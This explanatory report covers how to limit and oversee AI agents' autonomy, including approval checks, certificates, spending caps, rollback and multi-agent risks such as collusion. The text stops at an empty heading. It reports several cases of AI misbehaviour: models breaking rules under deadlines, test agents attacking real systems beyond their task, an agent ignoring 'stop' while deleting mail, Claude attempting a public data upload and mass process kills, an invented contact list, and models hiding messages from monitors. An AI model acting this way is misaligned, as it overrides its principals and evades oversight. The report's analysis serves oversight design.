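A manager who confirms every order within two seconds in effect has a level 5 agent, whatever level it is set to. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes checking approvals by measuring how long they take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. It also suggests mixing wrong proposals in with real ones to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking the wrong ones before they take effect. For example, the manufacturer could test its manager with a fake order for 5,000 bearings.

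Requiring more approvals could make people give each one less carefully. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. This is only a correlation, but it supports Anthropic's advice that laws should not require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it also has a commercial reason to oppose such a requirement. When the survey asked what would lead developers to grant more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned agents being bounded, observable or reversible.

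### Autonomy certificates

Customers and other companies cannot easily inspect an agent or watch its users, so they would need something like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. Each certificate would state the maximum autonomy level for one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Developers of other agents, or the agents themselves, could read it before dealing with the certified agent.

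An outside body would issue the certificate, and it could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a separate proposal for certifying agents, would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level.

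A new tool, model or operating environment would invalidate Feng and colleagues' certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though minor updates could get a faster review. *Soei* (2026) proposes a system for coding agents in which an agent earns a level for one type of task and automatically loses it if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This requires less paperwork, but a changed agent keeps working at the same level until its measured results get worse. Renewal before use suits agents that can do irreversible damage, while automatic demotion may be enough for agents whose errors are easy to fix.

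User settings are a harder problem for certificates. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but many users turn this off. A certificate based on the default would be wrong for those users, and one based on the most permissive setting would reveal little about how anyone else runs the agent. The issuing body could certify each setting separately or only certify products whose deployers can lock the setting. It would also have to specify that the approver is human, because Feng and colleagues' definition of a user includes other agents.

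A low autonomy level on a certificate does not guarantee low risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one that can earn it without approval. They use this point to criticize company safety frameworks whose thresholds depend on what an agent can complete alone.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building agents at the highest level of autonomy. Its scale grades agents by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own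 code "beyond predefined constraints".

Mitchell and colleagues compare the levels of autonomy on 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. As people give up control, errors can build up over more steps before anyone notices. At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist and can block some actions, such as communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a function the developers did not foresee, including one that overrides human control. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

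The paper draws on product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, so it gives reasons to expect more harm at higher levels of autonomy but does not measure how much more. Anthropic's records suggest that the stakes of a task matter as well. On scales of 1 to 10, Claude's ratings for routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while its ratings for retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Mitchell and colleagues could still reply that more autonomy would make either task riskier than it is now, but the ratings suggest that a ban based on autonomy alone would stop some fairly harmless agents and leave some riskier ones running.

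Some supporters of full autonomy hope that it would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others argue that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. But Feng and colleagues describe a case where human control might make the results worse. If the material is too complex for the user to understand, the user's corrections may introduce mistakes. Feng and colleagues would also consider level 5 agents in a closed environment that contains the consequences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and accept full autonomy only if the agent's effects are wholly contained, its alignment is robust and its capabilities are significantly limited.

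Which agents a ban on fully autonomous agents would cover depends on how it defines them. A purchasing agent with access to the company's bank account and no checkpoints could be at Feng and colleagues' level 5. If it only used ready-made tools, it would not be fully autonomous on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, and a ban using their definition would not cover it, even though it could spend all the money in the account. Coding agents write and run new code every day. Whether the ban covered them would depend on whether a sandbox or a list of permitted connections counted as a predefined constraint. If it did, developers could keep selling coding agents as long as they limited what the code could reach, and an inspector could test those limits.

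## How can limits on what an agent does alone be enforced?

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions. The manufacturer could tell its purchasing agent to use only approved suppliers and never to spend more than $4,000. But the model reads these instructions as text, along with everything else it receives, and nothing stops it from breaking them.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how well models follow such instructions. They had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation called for suppliers with ISO 14001 certification. The two certified suppliers charged at least $5,200 and took a week or more, while three uncertified ones charged about $3,000 and delivered in two or three days. The researchers varied the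 wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Mentioning a small fine made some of them comply less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34%, and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%, when told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. That fine was no larger than the saving from the cheapest supplier, so breaking the rule was likely to save money. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini returned to 100%.

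Deadlines had a stronger effect. In a version that mentioned the regulation and a small fine but gave no command, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model once an employee said the order was urgent. When the researchers added an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked, compliance rose to 100% in one model, Qwen 3.5, and was between 0% and 45% in the other eleven.

Averaged over all wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Those averages overstate disobedience, because one of the three wordings said the rule was not mandatory. Most of the models were also open-weight ones that a company might adapt for internal use, rather than the strongest available. Gemini's drop to 34% is harder to discount, because the command had not changed.

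The model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of 6,743 violations, so a person reading it could have noticed most of them. This safeguard may be weakening. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models have become harder to monitor through their visible reasoning. A limit that has to hold therefore needs software or people outside the model to enforce it.

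### Controls on a single action

Five such controls can apply to an action by the purchasing agent. The first determines whether the agent has the necessary tool, and the last determines whether anyone can reverse the result.

| Control | Who usually sets it | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | The deployer, from what the developer offers | The agent can't handle tasks that nobody foresaw |
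| Spending and data limits | The deployer; a payment service can add its own | Legitimate jobs just over the limit stop |
| Human approval | The developer chooses the default; deployers and users change it | The agent waits, and reviewing takes time |
| Interruption and shutdown | The developer builds it; the user or deployer triggers it | Work may be left half finished |
| Undoing an action | The deployer keeps backups; the other party decides on refunds | Backups take storage, and some steps must wait until they are final |

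Withholding a tool enforces a limit on what an agent can do. An agent with no way to send email can't send any, regardless of its instructions or any text an attacker plants. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that an agent that can write and run code may be able to build the missing tool itself.

Permissions also fail when they are too broad. AISI gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills, to give them the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used this access against real systems outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest tests, tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs as they happened.

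Users make the same mistake for convenience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written their own standing permissions by June 2026. Many of these permissions let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything. Narrower permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

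A spending limit is easy to enforce, since the payment tool can refuse any order above $4,000 without judging whether the purchase is sensible. If the limit applies to each order, though, the agent can still spend $5,000 by placing two orders for $2,500. A daily limit would prevent this, but it would also block the last legitimate order on a busy day.

Limits on how an agent handles data must account for where the data is going. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. The check is now meant to block any transfer of code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to send them must leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

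Such limits depend on software correctly recognising what a tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that reads tools' descriptions and labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In simulated bans on each type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

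### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if that person evaluates the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

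Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, but this does not by itself show carelessness, because most of those requests are probably harmless.

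People did better in an independent study by Yan. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what they had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

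| | Approve everything | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 81% of them to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants in the second group, who still approved 46% of them. Better detection therefore does not help much if people approve the actions it flags.

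The higher rejection rates in Yan's study may come from its short sessions and plain descriptions of each action. Coding agents often show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that, of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative approval requests. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

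Reviewers who put in more effort do not always catch an agent's mistakes. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but missed some hidden defects because they never ran the check that would have exposed them. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed the defects as on tasks where they found them.

Approval requests may work better if they are fewer and cover larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may dislike more of the plans, but they are at least reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. A request from the purchasing agent could show both: "Order 500 bearings for $3,900, as you asked;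 the supplier accepts cancellations until 5 p.m."

### Stopping an agent

If nobody objects in time, the next control is the stop button. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. A typed "stop" is just more text for the model to interpret, whereas a button connected to the harness can end the loop whatever the model does.

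A stop button can work and still be too slow. An agent that places an order every two seconds will place 30 in the minute a manager takes to notice and react. A single command can also do all the damage at once. Claude once tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of running software at Anthropic and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automated check caught the commands before they ran, which no human with a stop button could have done.

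Software can also trigger the stop. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the check breaks down, the deployer must either halt every agent or let them all run unchecked. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends halting them wherever regulation requires the control, so one faulty server could stop a company's purchasing for a day.

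### Undoing an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent's principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to the manufacturer's private stock file can meet all three. The bearings order fails the last two, because the supplier has received it and must agree to cancel it. Cancelling, perhaps for a fee, would compensate for the mistake but would not restore the earlier state. A leaked price list can't be recalled.

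Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their actions are. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. One author reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with only half of the draft labels, and rated most of the other tools less reversible. The true share may therefore be higher, though one AI-assisted review is weak evidence.

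Restoring a backup can itself cause damage. If a colleague edits the stock file after the agent does, restoring the earlier copy erases the colleague's work too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, software that merged the versions kept later edits when they were in separate paragraphs but had to leave overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls full rollback the most demanding of its six ways to intervene, because the system needs saved checkpoints and a compensating action for everything the agent has done since. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates the search for compensating actions, but where it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. A rollback could then leave the bearings order in place and still appear complete. *Task-State Governance* (2026) handles this more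 safely by marking the steps it cannot reverse, such as completed payments, before the user starts a rollback.

### When two permitted steps break a rule

Most of these controls check one action at a time, so they can miss the harmful combinations of permitted actions that Forrester warns about. Banks, for example, use information barriers to keep advisers who know about unannounced deals apart from traders. Suppose an advisory agent is allowed to read deal files and to ask a trading agent for analysis. If it reads a file on a planned takeover and then asks for an analysis of the target company, it has carried information about the deal across the barrier.

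*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes policies that judge each step in the light of the earlier ones. Before the agent acts, a policy engine calculates

π(agent, steps so far, proposed step, shared record) = a number from 0 to 1

The result is the probability that the proposed step would break a particular rule. The shared record holds relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which have read confidential data.

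| Proposed step | Permission for the single action | Policy on the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the takeover file | Allowed | 0; the engine records that the agent has deal data |
| Then ask the trading agent about the target | Allowed | 1; the engine blocks the request |
| Ask the same question without having read the file | Allowed | 0 |

A permission for single actions depends only on who is acting and what kind of action it is. The actions in the second and third rows match on both, so such a permission must allow both or forbid both. Forbidding them would stop the leak but also end the advisory agent's legitimate use of the trading agent. The shared record matters when the work is divided, for instance when one copy of the advisory agent reads the file and another asks the question.

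When several policies apply, the engine combines them into the probability that the step breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Depending on the result, the engine allows the step, blocks it, or pauses the agent to add a warning or ask a person. The formula treats the policies as independent, and small probabilities add up quickly. Twenty policies that each return 3% give a combined score of 46%, which could block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

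The numbers are also less exact than they look. The paper describes a working engine from Kyvvu, the company where two of its three authors work. By the paper's own account, the engine's scores indicate severity and are not yet true probabilities. To calibrate them, researchers would need many records of agents' work in which people had marked the real violations. The engine can also miss a violation inside a script that the agent runs as one step, and a capable agent might learn to keep every step below the threshold.

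The paper reports no experiments, but Waghmare and Sufi tested a simple rule of this kind on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their rule required approval before an agent that had read data could send anything to a destination not on an approved list. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify that action. A rule that only separated reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the read-write rule.

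That is a large gain for nine extra approvals, but all 11 additional catches depended on treating web visits as a possible way to send data out. Because the researchers replayed old runs, they could not observe whether a person would have rejected the action or whether the agent would have tried something else.

### A cap on consecutive actions

Policies like these work only for violations somebody has thought of. Osogami's proposal to limit consecutive actions without human involvement is meant for dangers nobody can list in advance, up to human extinction. Developers can leave plainly dangerous actions out of an agent's tools, so each remaining action should be harmless in normal circumstances, but a long combination of them can be dangerous. Nobody can observe the whole state of the world to judge whether a combination has made it unsafe, but the agent's actions are easy to record.

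Osogami therefore suggests basing the limit on experience. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators may assume that sequences of T actions carry low risk and permit them. After T actions, the agent must finish, stop or continue under a person's careful supervision. To raise the limit to T + 1, the developer must show that sequences of T actions also carry very low risk.

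When agents work together, the rule applies to the graph of their joint actions, in which each action is a point and lines show which actions fed into others. A graph of N actions is allowed once all graphs of N − 1 actions have proved very safe.

Suppose the cap is 20 actions. One purchasing agent takes 15 actions to collect quotes and passes the quotes to a second agent, which takes 15 more to negotiate and order. Each agent is within the cap, but their joint graph has 30 actions. A controller that counted the actions together would stop the work after the second agent's fifth action and call a person. Without a controller, the agents would have to report their actions to each other. If they influenced each other by chance, for example through a shared stock file, neither might detect their joint graph. Osogami says there is currently no solution to this problem.

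Under the proposal, a developer or deployer would file three items with a regulator, which would then decide whether to allow the agent. For the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The actions the agent may take alone | Search suppliers, request quotes, place orders up to $4,000, record purchases |
| The autonomy limit and how to measure it | 20 actions before a person must step in, counting every tool call |
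| Evidence that shorter sequences are safe | Records and test results from runs of up to 19 actions |

### Would the cap prevent harm?

Length is a weak proxy for harm. An agent can read 400 catalogue pages without hurting anyone, or empty a bank account in one transfer. Osogami accepts that length does not measure risk directly, but argues that a longer limit gives an agent more ways to do harm. That is a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't help in choosing between 20 and 2,000.

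The result also depends on which actions count. Osogami would allow regulators to count only actions with outside effects, such as messages and orders. If nine of each purchasing agent's 15 actions were searches or private notes, the pair would have 12 countable actions instead of 30 and could finish without involving a person. Developers would propose the definition and could combine several operations into one action, so a script that sends 1,000 emails might count once. A regulator would need a standard list of countable actions for each type of agent, with each operation in a script counted separately.

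Evidence about shorter sequences of actions is a poor guide to longer ones. A harmful plan that takes 20 actions may do no damage in the first 19, so a perfect safety record over 19 actions would be no evidence against it. Osogami's two standards of safety leave some margin, but the margin helps only if risk rises gradually as sequences get longer.

Tests would also provide only weak evidence of safety. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹⁹ different sequences of 19 actions, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction. If a developer ran 1,000 of them without harm, it could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of harm was below about 0.3% per run. At that rate, a million runs could produce up to about 3,000 harmful ones. This evidence may be enough for ordinary business mistakes, where the developer can collect more data, but it is far too weak for the catastrophes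 that concern Osogami.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes widening autonomy in stages, but based on an agent's demonstrated reliability at its work instead of a count of actions. This suits a business better, because reliability at placing orders is easier to measure than the safety of every possible sequence of actions. It has the same weakness against rare disasters. The paper uses an email agent as an example but does not test the framework.

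A cap also requires a way to count the agent's actions. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the cap, with the limit built into its objective. Counting in the harness would be safer, since Okamoto and colleagues' results show how easily a model disregards a rule it is supposed to apply to itself.

Even when the counter works reliably, the person it alerts may approve the next 20 actions without reading about the last 20. The cap does make careful review more practical. The purchasing agent's 40-action job would need one check halfway through instead of 40 separate approvals, and the manager could review the quotes, the plan and the total cost together. But a bad order placed at action 12 would already be with the supplier by then, so the manufacturer would still need a spending limit that applied from the first action.

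## What changes when agents interact with one another?

Limits on a single agent do not prevent failures caused by how agents affect one another. The two copies of the purchasing agent that both reordered bearings could each have stayed within a spending limit, and a manager who saw only one order would have had good reason to approve it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of safety tests, concludes that evaluations of single agents cannot predict such failures. Some would occur even if every agent were loyal to its principal, because principals have competing interests. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each bargain exactly as instructed and still lose a sale that both companies needed.

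### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to work together, as with the double order.
- Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, as with the lost sale.
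- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when sellers' agents keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. Each rule works well among drivers who share it, but the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The researchers gave the models incompatible rules and no chance to agree on one, so the result does not show how often agents would clash on real roads.

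As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they all took too much. The best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. The instructions were neutral, so a principal who told its agent to conserve might get a better result. But one company's restraint does little good if other companies' agents take whatever it leaves. Hammond and colleagues also give an everyday example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can cancel all but one later. Purchasing agents could reserve suppliers' stock in the same way.

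The best-known evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues studied the stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three. Both cite Assad and colleagues but give different figures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The pricing programs were much simpler than language models and had no explicit means of communicating.

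Language models can also communicate secretly. Motwani and colleagues had one model hide a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got the message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do so. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would do this without being told to. Still, it suggests that reading agents' messages will not reliably reveal collusion.

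Better models may reduce miscoordination, such as double orders, because they communicate better and predict others' actions better. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict between agents and collusion such as price-fixing could get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

### When one organisation governs every agent

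Who can prevent these failures depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs all the agents. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent that must approve orders before the purchasing agent sends them. The manufacturer sets both agents' permissions, can read everything that passes between them, and can switch both off.

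The approving agent may misread a request. If the purchasing agent writes "500 bearings, usual terms, by the 20th", the approving agent may assume the wrong factory instead of asking which one. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, including agents that withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. The main remedy is a structured handoff, a form with fixed fields such as quantity, price, date and delivery address. If the address is missing, the software rejects the form and the purchasing agent has to find it, but this check cannot catch a wrong address.

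False information can also spread from agent to agent. In 2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list, found nothing, and created an empty file with a matching name. The others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, they spent more than eight hours each searching for it, while people repeatedly told them there was no list.

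To prevent this, the manufacturer could label each shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on, and check the final result against the original request. It could also use models from different developers, although the Village did this and the error still spread.

Adding more agents to approve an order helps less than it seems to, because agents often make the same errors. If three agents that are each right 90% of the time vote on whether an order is correct, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Having agents vote without seeing one another's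 answers stops them from copying a confident mistake, but it does not remove errors they share from training.

The manufacturer can apply all of these controls itself, but it lacks a good way to test the whole system. The number of possible situations grows rapidly with each added agent, and the same starting point can lead to different results in different runs. Risk assessors also have to approve systems whose possible activities nobody can list in advance. Reid and colleagues report that many general-purpose systems never get beyond the experimental stage for this reason.

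### When several organisations share rules

In the second tier, the manufacturer sends its purchasing agent to an online marketplace where suppliers' agents quote prices. Each company governs its own agent, and the marketplace sets terms that bind them all. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

The suppliers' agents may learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two suppliers each sell 1,000 bearings a month at $7 per bearing. Each bearing costs them $5, so each supplier makes a monthly profit of $2,000.

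| What one agent does | How the other responds | Monthly profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the price at $7 | Does the same | $2,000 |
| Cuts the price to $6.50 | Matches it within minutes | $1,500 |
| Raises the price to $8 | Follows | $3,000, if customers keep buying |

After enough price changes, each supplier's agent has evidence that it loses money when it cuts its price and makes money when it raises it. The manufacturer then pays $500 more for its 500 bearings, although no supplier told its agent to collude.

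A seller has little reason to stop its agents from colluding on price, because it gains from the higher price. Reid and colleagues therefore assign the main controls to the marketplace, which could require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning and share the results, watch for prices that move together, and suspend the sellers involved. Hammond and colleagues mention research in which larger minimum price steps made collusion harder.

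Prices that move together are weak evidence of collusion, since a rise in the price of a shared input, such as steel, would have the same effect. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more when prices are high, so it has less incentive to look for collusion than a competition authority with access to its data would.

Another failure in this tier occurs when buyers' agents all react to the same signal. If one supplier cuts its price by 1%, hundreds of agents may order from it in the same minute. The supplier runs short and raises its price, and the agents all move to the next supplier, which also runs short and raises its price. Each agent has chosen the best available offer, but together they have made prices and stock levels unstable. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading similarly contributed to a fall that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value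 of American shares.

Stock exchanges limit such falls with circuit breakers, rules that pause trading automatically. A marketplace for agents could use one as follows:

1. The operator measures how many orders switch suppliers within a short period.
2. Above a first threshold, it delays each order by a few minutes, which gives suppliers time to update their stock and prices.
3. Above a second threshold, it pauses trading and alerts staff.
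4. Trading restarts once the staff have found the cause.

A pause also stops legitimate and urgent orders, so a factory might stand idle while it waits for bearings. And if agents can work out the thresholds, they may learn to stay just below them. For circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues advise keeping the trigger secret. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but also makes it harder for a company to challenge a pause that harmed it.

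The marketplace and its members could together apply most of these controls, but they would have trouble testing them. The manufacturer cannot copy its suppliers' agents into its laboratory, and the suppliers will not want to reveal how their agents negotiate. Vendors also use incompatible standards, so the marketplace's shared systems may not work with every member's agent.

### When nobody is in charge

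In the third tier, the purchasing agent searches the open internet and deals with the agents of unknown sellers. No marketplace has checked them, and no common contract applies.

A dishonest seller can register hundreds of identities and have them recommend one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A purchasing agent would then see hundreds of good reviews that all came from the same source. The number of accounts may be a poor measure of how many people are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents but could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. Running many agents is not fraud, but a reputation system that counted each agent as an independent source would be easy to manipulate.

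Malicious instructions can also spread through tools that many agents share. If an attacker alters a public price-comparison service, its answers could carry hidden instructions to every agent that uses it, and those agents could pass the instructions on in their summaries. Even a careful company would be exposed through a service it does not run. One assessment found 506 attempts to plant instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours, although the figure does not show how many succeeded.

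Agents are poor at judging whom to trust. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden deceivers, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the games, whereas the game is roughly even among skilled people. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat every unknown agent as untrustworthy, however cooperative it seems. The manufacturer could let its agent collect quotes from strangers but not pay them, cap its total dealings with any new seller, and have it treat the output of outside tools as information, never as instructions. These limits would work without anyone else's cooperation, but they would prevent the agent from accepting a genuine bargain from a new supplier.

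Other controls require public infrastructure. Publishers could sign their tools so that agents could detect altered versions. Identifiers tied to a verified principal would let a reputation system count 200 accounts with one owner as a single opinion. Standards for both exist, but nobody can make every agent use them, and no widely trusted body issues the identifiers. No single operator can stop a failure spreading across several platforms, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted other companies' business in an emergency.

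A company can move to a less governed tier without changing its software. For example, if a customer sends an agent to a customer-service agent built to talk to people, the company's agent is now dealing with one that the company does not govern. Honest customers would declare their agents if asked, but the company has no reliable way to detect undeclared ones.

### Which levers on groups are in use?

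Most levers for governing groups of agents already exist in some form, usually within one organisation or in an older industry. Versions that would work between organisations are mostly proposals.

| Lever | In use | Proposed or at an early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whole groups | Research simulations; tests of one organisation's own agents | Permanent test sites where rival companies enter their agents |
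| Marketplace entry rules | General terms for sellers; payment systems that recognise agents | Compulsory joint tests and monitoring for collusion between agents |
| Communication standards | Structured handoffs within some companies; vendors' own standards | Formats and definitions that work across vendors |
| Limits on numbers or spread | Rate limits on accounts; restrictions on an agent's connections | Caps that apply across several providers |
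| Circuit breakers | Stock exchanges; stop rules for single agents | Pauses across agent marketplaces or several platforms |
| Shared incident reporting | Public databases of known incidents | Routine sharing of near misses and failures found internally |

Payments are the most advanced area. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. This helps a marketplace decide which agents to admit, but it doesn't show how an agent will behave among other agents.

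Group tests can supply some of that information. The tester puts the agents in a sandbox, with the tools and permissions they will have in use, and lets them interact over many rounds. The test starts with a few agents and a small range of actions, then adds more of both. The tester also introduces faults, such as a late reply, a false search result or an agent that an attacker has taken over, and checks whether the group contains the problem or makes it worse.

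Results vary between runs, so the tester needs many of them. A group of agents that fails badly in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a bad failure. The results also soon go out of date if the other companies replace their agents, so a marketplace that tested agents only at entry would learn little about how they behaved six months later.

Communication standards address differences in how agents interpret the same term. A structured handoff ensures that both agents fill in a "delivery date" field, but the supplier may enter the day the bearings leave its warehouse, while the manufacturer expects them at the factory that day. Reid and colleagues recommend that members of a marketplace agree on what such terms mean. Before a sale becomes binding, both agents could also restate its terms in a fixed format for software or a person to compare.

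A limit on the number of agents works only if it applies to the whole group. Suppose each agent may start no more than three helpers, and each helper may do the same. After five generations there could be 364 agents, including the first, without any of them breaking the rule. A deployer therefore needs a cap on the total. Each helper should also have an expiry time, and an order to stop the first agent should stop all its helpers. Otherwise some could keep working after the deployer thinks the job is over.

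A deployer can limit spread by restricting which agents may contact one another. If nine agents may contact only a tenth, which coordinates them, the number of links to monitor falls from 45 to nine, but an attacker who takes over the coordinator can reach every agent. Osogami's proposed cap on joint actions would also restrict a group, but only if someone could observe the whole group.

Incident reporting is weakest for the failures that would be most useful to share. Databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor mainly collect harms that are already public. Companies find many subtler failures internally and keep quiet about them to protect their reputations. If one supplier discovered that a popular tool was passing on malicious instructions, an early warning could protect every other user. Marketplaces could require such warnings as a condition of entry, which would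 remove some of the disadvantage of being the only company to report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

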